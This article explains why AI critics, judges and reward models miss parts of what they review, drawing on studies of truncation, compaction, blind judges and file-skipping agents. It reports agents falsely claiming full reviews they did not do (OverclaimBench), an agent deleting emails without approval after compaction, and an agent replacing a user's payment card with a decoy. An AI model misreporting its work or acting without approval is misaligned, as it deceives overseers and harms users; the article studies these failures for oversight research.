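# Language models that critique without reading the whole input

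## What it means for a model to read, and how a critique can miss what is there

People now often use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to review work. Scientists ask them for comments on manuscripts, programmers have them check changes to code, and AI companies use them to score other models' answers during training. A review is useful only if it depends on what the reviewed text contains, and sometimes it does not. A model may report that a paper lacks an analysis it clearly contains, or praise the paper in terms that would fit any other in the journal.

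Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had scientists grade human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One paper projected future air quality in China using pollutant concentrations from CMIP6, a coordinated set of climate-model runs that tends to underestimate fine particles in heavily polluted regions. The AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, objected that the paper neither adequately discussed nor corrected this bias. It quoted a sentence from the manuscript as evidence and added that multiple studies had documented the underestimate. The scientist who graded the comment marked it factually incorrect. Lines 489 to 496 of the manuscript describe a calibration (Equation 5) that adjusts the modelled concentrations to observations from 2012 to 2017.

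The objection is good in general, and authors who ignored the bias would deserve it, but the claim about this manuscript is wrong. The review is fluent, specific and backed by a quotation, so readers cannot discover the error without going back to line 489.

Why it happened is harder to say. Kim and colleagues attribute errors of this type to the reviewing system exceeding its limit as it works through a manuscript, supplements and code, then losing details when it summarises what it has taken in so far. That is plausible, but the comment would look the same if the system had never opened that part of the file, or if the model had the lines in its input and did not use them.

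### Critics, judges and reward models

Claude Opus 4.5 was working here as a critic, a language model asked to find and describe faults in a text, a program or a record of work. Critics are already routine in software development. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes one that the company runs on nearly every code change its engineers propose, though a person still approves each change. After the company introduced it, the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%.

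A judge is a language model asked to give a verdict, such as a score or a preference between two answers, with or without reasons. Researchers also use judges to grade critics. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into scientific papers and had three models from different companies vote on whether each AI review had caught them.

Developers use a reward model to score another model's outputs, then train that model on the scores. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models as scalable proxies for human preferences. People cannot annotate at the scale training requires, especially when the record of a single research task runs to 25 pages or more. If a reward model always overlooks the same kind of content, the effect lasts longer than that of one mistaken review, because the model being trained learns to disregard that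 content.

A classic reward model takes a question and an answer and returns only a number, such as 3.7, so a developer can't tell from the output which parts of the answer affected the score. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) sorts reward models by whether they return a score, a score and a written critique, or only a critique, from which software extracts the score. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), the most common type of reward model that writes text is a language model prompted as a judge, so the same system can be called a judge in one project and a reward model in another.

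A model's written reasons can be turned into a number in several ways. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a design in which the model compares answers A and B in writing and then gives its verdict as a letter. The reward for A is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the letter "A" at that point. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) describes a hybrid in which one model writes a rubric and an evaluation. The reward model then takes in that text along with the answers and computes the number from its internal state at the position just before the written score.

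A checker can compare a model's written reasons with the text, as the grader did in the air-quality case, but the verdict may not be based on those reasons. Tang and colleagues found that with long inputs, reward models of this kind often wrote an explanation that contradicted their own choice, or gave a judgment that ignored the material it was supposed to be based on.

Critics and judges matter beyond journals and code because of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI work that people cannot fully check themselves. Several scalable oversight methods put an AI critic between the work and the person. If the critic misses part of the work, the person will have trouble noticing, because they needed the critic precisely because they could not go through everything.

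### Tokens and the context window

Before a language model processes a text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model takes one sequence of tokens and produces another. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) uses "context" for the input sequence for a single run, and "context window" for the hard limit on its length. Anthropic's *Context windows* also counts the model's response towards the window, which it compares to working memory.

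Context windows have become large. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, and lists several models that take a million. A manuscript of 8,500 words, the median in Kim and colleagues' study, fits many times over. Its attachments may not fit, however, as one paper in the study came with 8,285 code files. Standing instructions and earlier conversation also take up part of the window, as *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) points out. When the text exceeds the window, the earlier portions may drop out and chat users may never learn of it, so a researcher who uploads dozens of interview transcripts can receive a confident analysis that covers only some of them.

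A standard model runs the same series of calculations on every token in its context window, so it cannot skip a paragraph the way a person skimming can. A step called attention sets how much each token contributes to the processing of others. Passages differ in how much they affect the output, and the effect can be very small. A complaint that a model "didn't read" a passage may therefore refer to any of four events.

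### Four places where content is lost

The passage a critique misses may never have reached the model. For example, a converter may drop an equation from a PDF, or an interface may trim the text to fit the context window.

Material may be available to a critic and still go unopened. Many critics are agents, meaning models that can call tools such as a file viewer and choose which files to view. Kim and colleagues' AI reviewers worked this way. A critic's coverage is the share of the material under review that is both available and opened, and so enters the critic's context.

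A passage may enter a model's context and go unused. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tests whether a model can recite evidence separately from whether it can solve a problem with it. In one comparison, a model could still recite the evidence from a long input, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short version. Accuracy fell even when the added material was blank space. This loss is hard to observe in ordinary work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that after twenty turns an instruction was still in the context window but appeared nowhere in the model's stated reasoning. It also notes that this does not prove the instruction had no influence.

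Lastly, the critic may use the passage, find the fault, and leave it out of the review. Recall is the share of the real defects that a critic reports, and precision is the share of its reported defects that are real. Kim and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as a reviewer with a limit of five comments per paper and again with a limit of fifteen. Recall, which they measured against good criticisms made by human reviewers, rose from 26.6% to 42.3%, and precision did not fall. The agent could presumably have reported some of the extra findings under the tighter limit, though the larger allowance may also have led it to look further. It wrote an average of 3.6 comments under the first limit and 7.4 under the second, so it was not simply reaching the limit.

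Instructions about severity may have a similar effect. CodeRabbit, which sells code-review software, saw critical findings fall from 35 to 29 in its own test of Claude Opus 4.8. It tentatively attributes this to the model following "only report high-severity issues" more strictly than earlier models did. Anthropic does describe the model as unusually literal, but the explanation is still CodeRabbit's guess.

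The four losses compound. Take a defect at random from the material under review, and write D for the event that its passage is available to the critic, O for the passage entering the context, U for the critic using it, and R for the critic reporting the defect. Then

P(defect reported) = P(D) × P(O | D) × P(U | D, O) × P(R | D, O, U)

where the bar means "given that". With invented but unremarkable rates, 100 defects fare as follows.

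| Step | Chance of passing, given the earlier steps | Defects left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 0.95 | 95 |
| Opened | 0.80 | 76 |
| Used | 0.75 | 57 |
| Reported | 0.90 | 51 |

The product, 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.90, is about 0.51, so a critic that is fairly good at every step reports about half the defects. Better reasoning alone cannot take this critic past 76 of 100 defects, because the other 24 never enter its context. Raising the rate of use from 0.75 to 0.95 would bring the total to 65, while perfect delivery would bring it only to 54. To report 90 of 100 defects, a critic equally good at all four steps needs a rate of about 0.974 at each.

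The formula does not assume that the steps are independent, but each rate must be measured on the defects that survived the earlier steps. A rate of use measured on short, clean texts will overstate the critic's performance if the remaining defects are in long appendices.

It also assumes that the critic recognises the fault once it uses the passage. Real tests don't separate recognising a fault from using the passage, so a low score may reflect ignorance as much as lost content. In a test by Zubeldia and colleagues on astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% of the inserted errors with a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report, and 53.3% with 978 lines of detailed instructions. Each figure has a margin of about nine points either way. The model and the papers were the same, so delivery can hardly explain the gap. Much of it probably comes from use and reporting, although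 long instructions can also supply know-how. GPT-5.5 barely improved, from 60.5% to 61.3%. Either it was not losing what the longer prompt recovered for Claude, or the longer prompt did not recover it for GPT-5.5.

### What shows in the critique

The reader of a critique sees only the resulting flaws, not these steps. The same kind of loss can cause different flaws, depending on what the lost passage contained.

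If the passage would have answered an objection, the result is a false claim of absence, a criticism that something is missing when the input contains it. The air-quality comment is an example. In another case from Kim and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro criticized a paper on a powerful MRI scanner for not describing its imaging methods. The paper did describe them, but not under their own subheading.

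If the passage contained a fault, the result is a missed defect, a real fault that the critic does not report. The critique itself doesn't show that anything was missed, so researchers test for missed defects with planted defects, which are faults they insert at known places. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors such as flipped signs in equations and percentages that add up to more than 100. With the one-sentence prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 88% of the errors planted in the astrophysics papers.

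An unnoticed omission is something the text should contain but doesn't, and whose absence the critic fails to point out. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) deleted a psychology paper's disclosures about pre-registration (the public filing of a study plan in advance) and its statement that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. None of the AI systems he tested raised either omission. The four-step chain fits this symptom poorly because there is no passage to deliver or open. The critic has to know what belongs in such a paper and check for it.

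Generic comments would fit almost any text. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) records a review by one of Meta's Llama models that ended in 64 consecutive short sentences of praise, including "The study has been well-designed and well-executed." This was an extreme breakdown in the model's text generation, but milder runs of stock praise appeared in four more of the 31 reviews it wrote for papers in *Nature Communications*.

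False claims of absence lower a critic's precision, while missed defects and unnoticed omissions lower its recall. A generic comment may well be true, so it doesn't necessarily lower either measure. Precision can also take more work to measure than recall. Litvak could compute recall because he knew which 100 errors he had planted, but he could not compute precision, which would have required experts to check every comment.

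A critic can also misunderstand a passage it has used, which is a different failure from all four symptoms. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on farming and biodiversity for building global projections on weak models, and correctly quoted the share of variance that the models' main factors explained, 0.05 to 0.36. The grader replied that 0.36 is impressive for ecology. The error came from misjudging what is normal in the field, so rereading the manuscript would not have fixed it.

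*Sem-Detect* (2026), a study of how to recognise AI-written reviews, makes a similar distinction. Its checking prompt counts a claim as a hallucination only if the reviewer asserts something objectively false about the paper, and accepts anything that could plausibly come from misreading or faulty reasoning. Some comments could fall on either side. GPT-5.2 objected that a genetics tool had been validated on data too close to its training data. The grader called the point valid but somewhat offset by tests on other organisms, which the review did not mention. The comment doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 lost track of those tests or considered them and gave them no weight.

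## Content that never reaches the critic

Software assembles a model's input before the model runs. It may trim a document, convert it from another format, replace an earlier conversation with a summary, select excerpts, or pass on a piece of work without the material it was based on. Often the critic cannot tell that anything is missing, because the remaining text reads normally.

### Cuts at a length limit

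Truncation shortens a text that is too long by keeping only its beginning, or its beginning and end. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, states a rule for documents that exceed the context window: the software reserves room for the model's answer, keeps the instructions whole and cuts the document from the end. A critic under such a rule would get all of its instructions but only part of the document. Unless the software marks the cut, a report that lost its last chapter looks like a report that never had one, and the critic may well complain about the missing conclusion.

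Some judging scripts cut text to far less than the context window can hold. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tests models on Indian financial regulations, describes a script that cut each question to 600 characters, each reference answer to 300 and each answer under review to 500. Three hundred characters is about fifty words, so a correct answer could have looked unsupported if its support came later in the reference answer. The researchers have since removed these undisclosed cuts, and the script now checks that every prompt fits.

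A text that stops mid-sentence gives the judge a clue that content is missing, but judges don't use it reliably. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) compared scores for 35 answers that broke off with those for 365 that didn't. GPT-6.1 Sol rated the broken-off answers slightly more complete, at 0.807 against 0.781. Qwen3.8-27B rated them much less relevant, at 0.607 against 0.990. The broken-off answers were not a random sample, so the scores could differ for other reasons too.

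Restoring the missing text does not always help, because a judge can miss errors even when it has the full transcript. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studied a judge of customer-service agents for a simulated airline and shop. The software cut the middle out of any transcript over 12,000 characters, which affected 57 of the 120 conversations that people had also labelled. When Im reran the judge on the full transcripts, its agreement with the human labels rose by at most two percentage points. In 11 conversations, the agent had changed a customer's record against company policy, for instance by cancelling a booking that was not eligible for cancellation. The judge passed all 11 on the trimmed transcripts and 10 on the full ones. Adding the policy document did not help this judge. A stronger model with the policy caught all 11, but it also failed most of the conversations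 that the agent had handled correctly.

### Conversion from PDF

A PDF mostly records which characters to draw at which position on a page, so software that converts it to plain text has to guess the reading order, the columns of each table and the structure of each equation. Even when a person can read the page easily, the extracted text may list a table's numbers without their columns, turn 10⁻³ into 10-3, or omit an equation that was stored as an image.

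A critic can often recognise garbled symbols as a conversion problem, but errors that leave normal-looking text are more dangerous. If a table has an empty cell, the values to its right can shift one column left and still form a plausible row. Nothing in the row then shows that it is wrong, and the critic may report the converter's mistake as the author's. Models that accept images can read the page image directly, though the result then depends on how well they read small print.

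### Summaries that replace the record

Agents that work for hours produce more text than fits in their context window. When the record nears the limit, the software typically asks a model to summarise it, deletes the original from the context and continues from the summary, which is called compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* treats whatever the summary leaves out as lost to the model for the rest of the session. Kim and colleagues suspected this kind of loss in the air-quality review.

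Summaries lose more of a longer record because they do not grow with it. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that four models of 8 to 120 billion parameters wrote summaries of about the same length however long the input was. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted standing instructions into long records and found that the summaries kept 17% of them on average. In one set of agent sessions, the summaries kept about 90% when the record was 10,000 tokens long, and the share fell as the record grew towards 100,000.

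Wang and colleagues also asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had omitted the instruction to wait.

Most of the models in that study were small. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran frontier models on long tasks while software compacted their records into summaries. One task was to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule, and about two were missing after ten summaries. Scores for the models with the largest context windows barely changed, however often the software compacted their records. The agents could reread their files on disk, but the rules existed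 only in the conversation.

In real sessions with users, compaction dropped instructions about how to work about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A critic's brief is mostly instructions about how to work, such as "look in the supplement before you call something missing". Neither study tested critics. If the same pattern holds for critics, compaction during a long review would tend to drop the instructions that guard against wrongly calling something missing.

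*Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that errors made in summarising don't show in the summary alone, so the critic cannot find such a gap by inspecting it. The critic could go back to the original if the software saved a copy, but when Salle and colleagues saved one and told the agent where it was, scores did not improve. Wang and colleagues had more success with software that extracts standing instructions from the record and appends them to each summary as a separate list. Over 90% of the instructions then survived.

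A bad digest can also make a checker reject good work. Im tested a checker that reviewed each change to a customer's record before it was made, using a short digest of the evidence. In the conversations that Im traced, the digest had left out the order's status and the fact that the customer had proved their identity, so the checker rejected valid requests as unproven. Its claim that proof was missing was true of the digest but false of the full evidence.

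### A judge without the source

Sometimes the judge gets the whole text under review but not the material that the text should agree with. Many judging prompts contain a question and an answer but omit the documents the answer drew on or the instructions the system was following. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents this kind of judge as a function of the work and the context supplied with it. Such a judge cannot fetch missing evidence before it gives a verdict.

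In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured how much worse a judge performs without the source material. They ran the same judge with the same instructions on the same items twice, once without the source (the "blind" judge) and once with it (the "informed" judge). Most of the items came from public datasets in which people had already marked the errors.

In one item, someone wanted to know what people typically pay to build another storey onto their home. The answering system retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them, although the first gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, possibly up to $500. The reply would have been appropriate if the passages had lacked this information, and the blind judge, which could not see them, found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When given the passages, the same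 judge flagged the reply and quoted the prices.

That item comes from RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on retrieved passages. Kumar and colleagues scored judges on this dataset by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The strongest judge, Claude Opus 4.8, costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest judge in the test. It scored 0.217 without the source, while a mid-tier judge scored 0.336 with the source.

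LLM-AggreFact is a collection of claims that people have checked against documents. Three judges were tested on it with and without the documents. They were scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone. Without the documents, the judges scored 0.565 to 0.587, which is closer to the 0.5 expected from guessing than to the 0.775 to 0.795 they scored with the documents.

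Blind judges may still flag errors. On a set of news summaries, the blind judge flagged 93% of the wrong sentences, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct ones and its recall fell slightly, so the gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. On RAGTruth, whether the source also improved recall depends on how complaints are matched to marked errors. Under a generous method, recall rose from 65% to 91% with the source, while under a strict one it was 95% without the source and 92% with it. The F1 scores above avoid this problem because they use the dataset's own scoring method.

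Kumar and colleagues explain the deficit with the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Under this theorem, no processing of data can add information about the source the data came from. If a judge computes its verdict from the answer alone, the verdict therefore cannot carry more information about the retrieved passages than the answer does.

Suppose that, in many cases like the house question, the system gives the same reply, that it cannot determine the cost. The reply is correct in the share p of cases where the passages contain no prices, and wrong in the rest. The blind judge receives the same words every time, so it cannot distinguish the correct replies from the wrong ones. Its accuracy over these cases is at most the larger of p and 1 − p, which it reaches only by always giving the more likely verdict.

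A judge may have rough information about building costs, and it can detect contradictions within a text, but neither shows whether these three passages contained a price. The inequality also does not give the size of the deficit, and Kumar and colleagues did not estimate any of the quantities in it.

Their theory predicted numbers poorly. They wrote down 83 testable predictions before the experiments and tested 81. Of those, 32 met the standard they had set, and 50 went in the predicted direction. All the authors work at the company Hosho, and they kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot confirm when they wrote them. The basic contrast between blind and informed judges was among the predictions that held, and it rests largely on public labels.

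Adding the source text does not always help much. For translations out of English, it lowered recall by 7 to 11 points. On summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, apparently because the judge could not use such a long source.

Evidence from another company supports this. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) looked for harm done by AI agents, using two judges built on the same model. One read the record of what the agent did, and the other could inspect the files and accounts the agent left behind. In one case, the agent had replaced a user's payment card with a decoy. The record showed only that the agent had written a card, so the substitution was visible only in the stored profile.

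Across two test environments with 66 confirmed harms, the judge that read the record caught 53%. Adding a second judge that inspected the results, and counting a harm as caught if either judge flagged it, raised this to 94%. In a third environment the gain was smaller, from 67% to 77%, and the judge that inspected the results raised more false alarms, flagging 14 of 86 harmless cases while the other judge flagged 6. A single judge given both the record and the results missed more harms than the judge that could only inspect the results. It also made about half as many checks, so it may have settled for the agent's own account.

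### Acting on a blind judge's criticism

A person can ignore a bad review, but many automated systems revise their work in response to a judge's criticism without a person checking. Kumar and colleagues tested the effect of this by having a small model answer a task, then revise its answer after a judge commented. They scored the results automatically against known constraints or answers to avoid relying on a second judge.

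The main test used IFEval, a set of instructions with constraints that software can check, such as a required length or keyword. The other two datasets contain factual questions (HaluEval QA) and arithmetic problems (GSM8K).

| After one revision | IFEval: constraints met | HaluEval QA: correct answers | GSM8K: correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge's criticism | 70% | 73% | 85% |
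| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Informed judge's criticism | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Report from an error-free checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, revising with the blind judge's criticism gave worse results than revising without criticism. Told only to revise, the small models repaired 98 constraints and broke 56. With the blind judge's comments, they repaired 90 and broke 331. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of those 331 as faults. It had not mentioned the other 146, which broke as a side effect of other edits. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of constraints met fell from 85% to 73%, 71% and then 68% over three rounds of criticism and revision.

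The blind judge in this test saw only the response, without the request that prompted it, which is harsher than most real set-ups. In a follow-up closer to ordinary use, the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints, as if a company had put them in separate instructions to the model. The judge's criticism still lowered the share of constraints met by 8 points, to about 14 points below the share met after simply asking for a revision.

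The other datasets support a weaker claim. On the factual questions, a blind judge's criticism and a bare request to revise did about equally badly. On arithmetic, the bare request was by far the worst, perhaps because a model told to revise a correct solution has nothing to check it against and changes it anyway. When Kumar and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge instead, its blind criticism again lowered the results on all three datasets, though the drop on arithmetic was within the margin of error. Its informed criticism improved them by 6 to 16 points. Criticism from the original judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, helped little even when it had the source, so access to the source doesn't guarantee useful feedback.

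### Excerpts in place of the whole source

Giving the critic a whole source can be expensive or impossible, so retrieval is the usual substitute. Software splits the source into pieces, scores each by its similarity to a query and passes the highest-scoring few to the critic. The critic gets coherent passages, possibly labeled as excerpts, but not the rest of the source. If it writes that the source never mentions something, its evidence covers only the excerpts.

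A judge can keep nearly all of its recall when it sees only well-chosen excerpts. Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim under review, which came to 11% of the source. Its recall was 0.908, compared with 0.927 when it had the full source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, enough to miss the study's preset target. When they removed those sentences and supplied the other 89%, false alarms nearly tripled.

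Extra material did less harm than missing material. Burying the true source among two, five or ten irrelevant documents cost 2 to 5 points of recall. Supplying the wrong document altogether was much worse, and the judge did not recognise the mistake. It flagged more of the text, and false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. (These figures come from a different set-up, so they don't compare directly with the 3.36 above.)

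A correct reference answer can also mislead a judge. When the judge evaluating news summaries was given a good human-written summary along with the article, it lost 82% of the precision it had gained from the article. It seems to have treated anything absent from the human summary as unsupported, even though an article can have many acceptable summaries. A reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer.

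Selecting passages by their similarity to the claims under review finds evidence for what a text says, but it can miss passages that the text should have mentioned and didn't.

### Code review with and without the repository

In code review, the reviewer may see only the "diff" (the lines a programmer has added or removed) or may have access to all the project's files. A diff can look correct and still break a function elsewhere that depends on the old behaviour. A reviewer who sees only the diff does not see that function, and so lacks information needed to judge the change.

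In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) gave GPT-5 access to the repository and the ability to run code. It caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the diff. With only the diff, it still made many valuable comments but raised many false alarms, much like the blind judge of news summaries. However, OpenAI was assessing its own product, and it added repository access and code execution together, so running the code may account for much of the gain.

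A different Kumar (2026) found the opposite in *SWE-PRBench*, which gave eight models 350 code changes with varying amounts of context. All eight reviewed worse as the context grew. But the "full context" version was only about 2,500 tokens long, compared with 2,000 for the version with the diff and a summary. Some changes added nearly 800 lines, which would not fit in either. The added context may have pushed out parts of the diff, in which case the experiment measured the effect of truncation more than the effect of access to a repository.

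Retrieved excerpts give the critic some of the surrounding context, but not all of it. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) added neighbouring code and similar past changes to the fragment under review. Its main score rose by 3.76 points when the model could list several issues, but by only 1.16 when it had to name the main one.

*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 200 code changes, with and without three retrieved excerpts. It concludes that retrieval by word matching badly hurt Claude Sonnet 4.5 and helped DeepSeek-V3.2, but this appears to rest on mislabelled rows in the overall results table. That table lists Claude's recall with word matching as 35.75%. The paper also reports recall separately for issues that require the diff, the file or the repository. Averaging Claude's separate figures,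 weighted by the number of issues of each kind, gives 43.59%, which the overall table lists as GPT-5.2's recall. The same calculation reassigns all five rows to other models. With the labels corrected, word matching changed no model's recall by more than about 1.3 points.

The excerpts did not help much with issues that require the wider repository either. GPT-5.2 found 42.9% of those issues without any excerpts and 40.3% with excerpts chosen by word matching. The first figure is surprisingly high for a model with no access to the wider repository. This may be partly because Zhang and colleagues built much of their answer key from comments that AI reviewers, including GPT-5.2, wrote and experts then checked.

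When the models ran as agents that could explore the repository freely, Claude's precision rose from 8.7% to 39.9%, but its recall fell from 42.9% to 10.1% because it wrote about a twentieth as many comments. The other four models also lost most of their recall, and their precision rose much less or not at all. The agent software changed both how much the models reported and what they could open, so these figures don't isolate the effect of access.

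A diff leaves out the rest of the repository and, when an AI agent wrote the code, the record of the agent's plans, failed attempts and tests. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, gave reviewers the diff and the repository, then added this record. In one case the agent had noted its assumption that a new function would respect users' custom settings. The reviewer tested that assumption and found it was false.

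Across all tasks, access to the full record raised average recall from 23.0% to 25.9%, with gains in four of six set-ups. A version that kept mainly the agent's own messages reached 29.0%, and one that organised the record into a map with links to the evidence reached 30.4%.

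## Agents that open only some of the files

Once a whole folder is available to an agent, its coverage depends on which files it opens and when it stops.

### How an agent reviews a folder

Suppose a user gives an agent access to a folder of 200 source files and asks for a one-page brief on security. At first, none of the files' text is in the agent's context. The model typically starts by requesting a list of the files, and the software adds their names to the context. The model may then search for a word such as "password", which adds the matching lines but not the rest of those files. It opens the files that look important, sometimes only in part. After each result, it either calls another tool or ends the review by writing the brief.

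Some agents can delegate work to subagents, which are separate runs of a model with their own context windows. Each subagent reads its share of the files and sends back its findings, so the main agent often writes about those files without having read them itself.

An agent that stops after listing the files has the name payment.py but none of the code in it. If it relies on searches, it will miss flaws in code that doesn't contain its search terms. If it delegates, it may have no record of which files the subagents skipped. The finished report can look much the same in each case, because a model can write a plausible account of a billing service from file names, a few central files and general knowledge of such services.

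### OverclaimBench

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents stop before opening every file, and what they then tell the user. Its test, OverclaimBench, has five file-review tasks, each with one to four planted defects.

| Task | Files | Tokens in the folder | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
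| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 17,381 | 4 | The service stores full card numbers |
| Review of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 53,616 | 1 | A fraud alarm's response is switched off |
| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 99,792 | 4 | A batch request checks permission for the first account only |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 380,878 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
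| Planning a software team's next work period | 519 | 133,374 | 3 | A backup job reports success while failing |

Before running any agents, Smyth and colleagues listed every line needed to recognise each defect. They checked that a model given only the relevant files reported the defect and stopped reporting it once they fixed it.

They tested twelve models, running each one 20 times on each task. Eight were proprietary and ran in their makers' own command-line software, such as Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's. The other four were open-weight and ran in Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The prompts did not press the agents to cut corners or hide anything, and they asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. Every run ended on its own.

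Every folder fit in the proprietary models' context windows, so lack of space can't explain why those models skipped files. The smallest of these windows, Grok-4.6's, holds 500,000 tokens. The proofs take up 76% of it, and every other folder takes up 27% or less. The security audit is about 40 pages of text. Smyth and colleagues could not rule out lack of space as an explanation for the open-weight models.

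The measure of what an agent read is based on the complete record of its tool calls and their results. A file counts as touched if a tool result contained at least one line that appears in no other file in the folder, whether the agent opened the file or only found the line through a search. Lines that a subagent read also count, but a file name alone does not.

An agent that has seen one line of a 300-line file counts as having touched it, so the number of untouched files understates how much goes unread. Only 19.3% of runs read every unique line in the folder. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. In one of the proof reviews, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol touched all 240 files, read 57% of the lines and reported that it had read all the proofs, which the benchmark does not count as a false claim.

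The standard is also strict in that a run counts as incomplete if it misses one file out of 519. In a follow-up experiment with six of the models, agents working without subagents touched 86.9% of the files on average, so the typical incomplete review still covered many of the files.

### How often agents skipped files, and what they reported

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of the 1,140 runs, or 67.9%. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, compared each agent's report with the list of files the agent had touched. In 409 of the incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a full review. In another 213, it did not mention the gap, although the prompt had asked about scope. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading. Together, these reports make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. In the remaining 152, the agent admitted that it had not covered everything.

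| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs: false claim of full review | Incomplete runs: silent about the gap | Incomplete runs: gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
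| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks) | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 63% | 22% | 15% |

Claude Fable 5 completed the most reviews, but when its review was incomplete, it claimed full coverage about three times out of four. Claude Opus 5 reported its gaps most often, in 41% of its incomplete runs. The three GPT-5.6 models reported theirs in 14 of 219 incomplete runs. Smyth and colleagues found no sign that stronger models report their gaps more honestly within either the Claude or the GPT family.

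In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read all 240 in full. In a release check, Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of 221 modules but wrote that it had read all of them, "not a sample". It reported three of the four planted defects and missed the fourth, which was in a file it hadn't opened.

An agent's report could be accurate and still not disclose that it had left files unopened. In a release check, GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules." It had, but compiling a program doesn't put its text into the model's context, and the agent had not opened 85 of the files. Agents in other runs plainly stated what they had not read. In a different proof review, Claude Opus 5 said it had read 74 of 240 proofs line by line and described the largest unread group as "the main gap in what I'm telling you."

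The distinction between a false claim and silence depends partly on wording, so the split between those two columns is less certain than the share of admissions. Smyth and colleagues ran the judge eight times on each incomplete run, and all eight verdicts agreed for 705 of the 774. Most disagreements were about whether a report had asserted full coverage or only implied it. The agreement shows that the judge is consistent, though it could still be consistently too harsh or too lenient.

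The overall rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues spread the evidence over many connected files because simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mainly by running Claude Opus on them, which may have biased the comparison against Anthropic's models. They keep the files private to prevent future models from training on them, so outsiders need approval to repeat the test exactly.

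### Defects in unread files

The files that agents skip are not always unimportant. When agents falsely claimed a full review, they missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% when they opened every file. When they skipped files and didn't mention it, they missed 42.0%.

The false claim does not cause the misses. Runs in which the agent admitted its gaps did worst, missing 76.8% of defects, partly because many of them were proof reviews, where defects were hardest to find. The comparison therefore mixes differences in reading with differences between tasks. When an agent admits its gaps, though, the user knows not to take the review as evidence that the work has no other defects.

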